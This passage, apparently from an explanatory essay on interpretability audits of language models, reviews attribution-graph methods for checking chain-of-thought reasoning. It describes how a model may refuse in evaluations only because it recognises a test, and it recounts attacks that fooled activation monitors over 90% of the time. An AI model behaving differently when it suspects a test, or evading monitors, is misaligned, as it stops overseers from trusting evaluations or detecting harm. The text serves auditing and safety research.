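Auditors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer. Two recent projects use attribution graphs to check this reasoning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect incorrect reasoning steps by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a graph for each step and summarised it with statistics such as the number of active features, the strength of their influence and the density of connections. They then trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

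The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 0.92 for arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best simpler method. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it was 0.70 compared with 0.63. These improvements are real but not enough for an audit. To catch 95% of the wrong steps on GSM8K, the classifier would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. On logic problems, where only 0.2% of steps were wrong, a similar setting would flag about 416 correct steps for every error it caught.

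The classifier also transfers poorly between tasks. Trained on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and trained on GSM8K it scored 0.46 on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together largely fixed this for arithmetic and GSM8K, but an auditor can't train on kinds of error that nobody has seen yet.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to show that the graphs reveal causes of errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the second 7. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. In another example, they fixed an error by strengthening a feature that was too weak.

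These interventions show that particular features can cause or prevent particular errors, at least in the modified model, where transcoders replace the MLP layers. Nobody intervened on the statistics the classifier relies on, so we don't know from these experiments whether those statistics cause errors. Two successful repairs are also too few to estimate how often this approach would work, and Zhao and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

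A chain of thought can be correct without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect this kind of mismatch. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, choose a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
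2. Build a small attribution graph around those tokens, and compress it into a list of numbers.
3. Represent the same sentence a second way, by averaging the model's activations over its tokens.
4. Link the sentences into two larger graphs, one for each representation, and measure the distance between them. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The method classified 69–78% of examples correctly on four datasets, compared with 53–74% for a language model judging the text. The researchers trained the method to make the distance between the two representations small for examples labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful, so the distance isn't a direct measurement of the gap between what the model wrote and what it computed. The labels came from human annotators, who can't see the model's computation, so the results show that something in the representations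 predicts the annotators' judgements. Shen and colleagues change tokens to choose where to trace, but they don't intervene on the features in the resulting graphs, so the results aren't evidence of causation.

### "The model refused because it recognised a test"

Suppose that an auditor wants to explain why a model refused a harmful request during an evaluation. If it refused because it recognised the test, it might comply with the same request from a real user. The auditor's case has four links:

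1. A certain feature represents recognition of a test.
2. This feature activates a second one, which represents caution.
3. The caution feature makes the model refuse.
4. What holds on the evaluation prompts also holds in deployment.

If an auditor is 90% confident in each of the four links, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 60%. Each link has a 10% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%. If the links are independent, confidence in all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It could be higher, up to 90%, if the links tend to fail together, for example because one mislabelled feature would undermine several of them. To guarantee 90% confidence in all four, the auditor would need 97.5% confidence in each.

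Even certainty about all four links wouldn't establish the claim, because each link can be true without the whole chain holding. Recognising a test might make the model more likely to refuse by one route but less likely by another, because a request in a made-up scenario seems less harmful, and the two effects could cancel out. The request may also be so harmful that the model would have refused it even without recognising the test.

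The auditor needs to test the whole claim at once. One approach is to write each request in two versions, with and without signs of a test, and compare four conditions. The refusal rates here are invented:

| Condition | Refusals |
|---|---|
| Signs of a test | 90% |
| No signs of a test | 50% |
| Signs of a test, recognition feature set to its value without them | 60% |
| Signs of a test, only the caution feature changed, to its value in the third condition | 75% |

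Suppose signs of a test raise a model's refusal rate by 40 percentage points. Resetting the test-recognition feature to its value without those signs removes 30 of those points, and changing only the caution feature removes 15. If interactions between the features are small, the auditor could say that the recognition feature accounts for most of the effect and that about half of its influence passes through the caution feature. The auditor should let the model's attention patterns change during these interventions. The auditor should also change random features by the same amount for comparison, and check that harmless requests still get sensible answers.

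Two versions of a prompt rarely line up token by token, so the auditor might have to replace the feature's value with its average over the version without signs of a test. More importantly, all four conditions use the auditor's own prompts. To support the fourth link, the auditor would have to replay a sample of real requests, measure how active the recognition feature is on them, and repeat the intervention on those requests.

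The Sonnet 4.5 experiment skipped the middle of this chain because Anthropic changed the recognition directions and measured the final behaviour, so it didn't have to assume that two separate effects combine into one. It is less certain what the directions represent and whether the result applies to deployment. A direction could combine recognition of a test with a tendency to behave ethically, in which case suppressing it would cause misbehaviour even if recognition played no part. Anthropic considers this unlikely, because the contrasting descriptions don't mention good or bad behaviour, but says it can't rule it out.

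### Can a network do the same thing in too many ways?

Some critics doubt that studying components can ever give much assurance about a network. They argue that a network can represent the same concept, or produce the same behaviour, in many ways, so a monitor or a circuit might cover one and miss the rest.

The critics' best evidence is a 2024 study by Bailey and colleagues, who attacked monitors that read a model's activations to detect harmful output. They optimised the input text or input embeddings so that the model would produce harmful content while its activations looked harmless. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of them. In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly retrained the monitor on all previous attacks and attacked it again, and they were still finding successful attacks after more than 70 rounds. The critics also point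 to self-repair, which typically made up for about 70% of the loss in the Chinchilla 7B experiments.

Bailey and colleagues searched for activations that would fool the monitors, and their strongest attacks changed the embeddings directly, which an ordinary user can't do. It isn't clear how often a model would hide its activations like this without such an attacker. The monitors only read activations, so the study doesn't show how well causal interventions would do against the same attacks.

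The refusal-steering study provides some contrary evidence. The researchers found three steering vectors, one from a difference of averages and two from different training methods. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. But the circuits that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%, and in the two models where the researchers tested this, a circuit found for one vector worked for the others. Different activations can therefore lead to the same behaviour through largely the same components. However, all three vectors acted at the same layer, and nobody had designed them to avoid each other's circuits.

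Researchers can favour internal evidence and still accept that networks are flexible. Anthropic recommends making audits of model internals a standard part of pre-release safety testing, because they can reveal differences between a model's behaviour in evaluations and in deployment. In the transcript about deleted files, for example, the unsteered model refused and didn't mention a test, so reading its response would have given no reason to doubt that it would refuse elsewhere.

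The critics' argument is much stronger against claims of absence than against claims of influence. If suppressing a direction reliably makes a model misbehave, that finding stands even if suppressing other directions would do the same. But an auditor who finds no active deception feature hasn't ruled out other ways the model could represent deception. The auditor can still claim irrelevance within stated limits on effect size and conditions, but that claim can't cover mechanisms outside the auditor's set of features, which are what the critics worry about.

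### Internal evidence in a written safety argument

Developers do have to argue for absence at some point. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. It supports this claim with experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, how Anthropic trained the current models, and the alignment assessment. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, the alignment assessment included the experiments on test recognition.

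This structure is safer than a chain of inferences because the conclusion can survive if one line of support is weak. But the lines aren't fully independent. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, the current alignment assessment is weaker evidence, and so, probably, is the experience with earlier models, to the extent that it came from similar tests. Anthropic lists underestimated evaluation awareness as a limitation of its argument. Other claims concern whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the harm from misalignment, which they can do even when nobody can explain why a model misbehaved.

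So far, incidents have changed the overall risk rating more than internal evidence has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, keeps the rating at "low".

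Anthropic recommends making internal audits standard but doesn't specify what they must show. An auditor could meet the recommendation with a well-controlled intervention, or with just a list of features that were active when the model misbehaved. Based on the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, auditors could at least be required to fix the steering strength before seeing the results, give every direction a control of equal strength, and report how many outputs they excluded as garbled. Anthropic says that more systematic ways to choose the strength and detect degraded output would increase confidence in such experiments.
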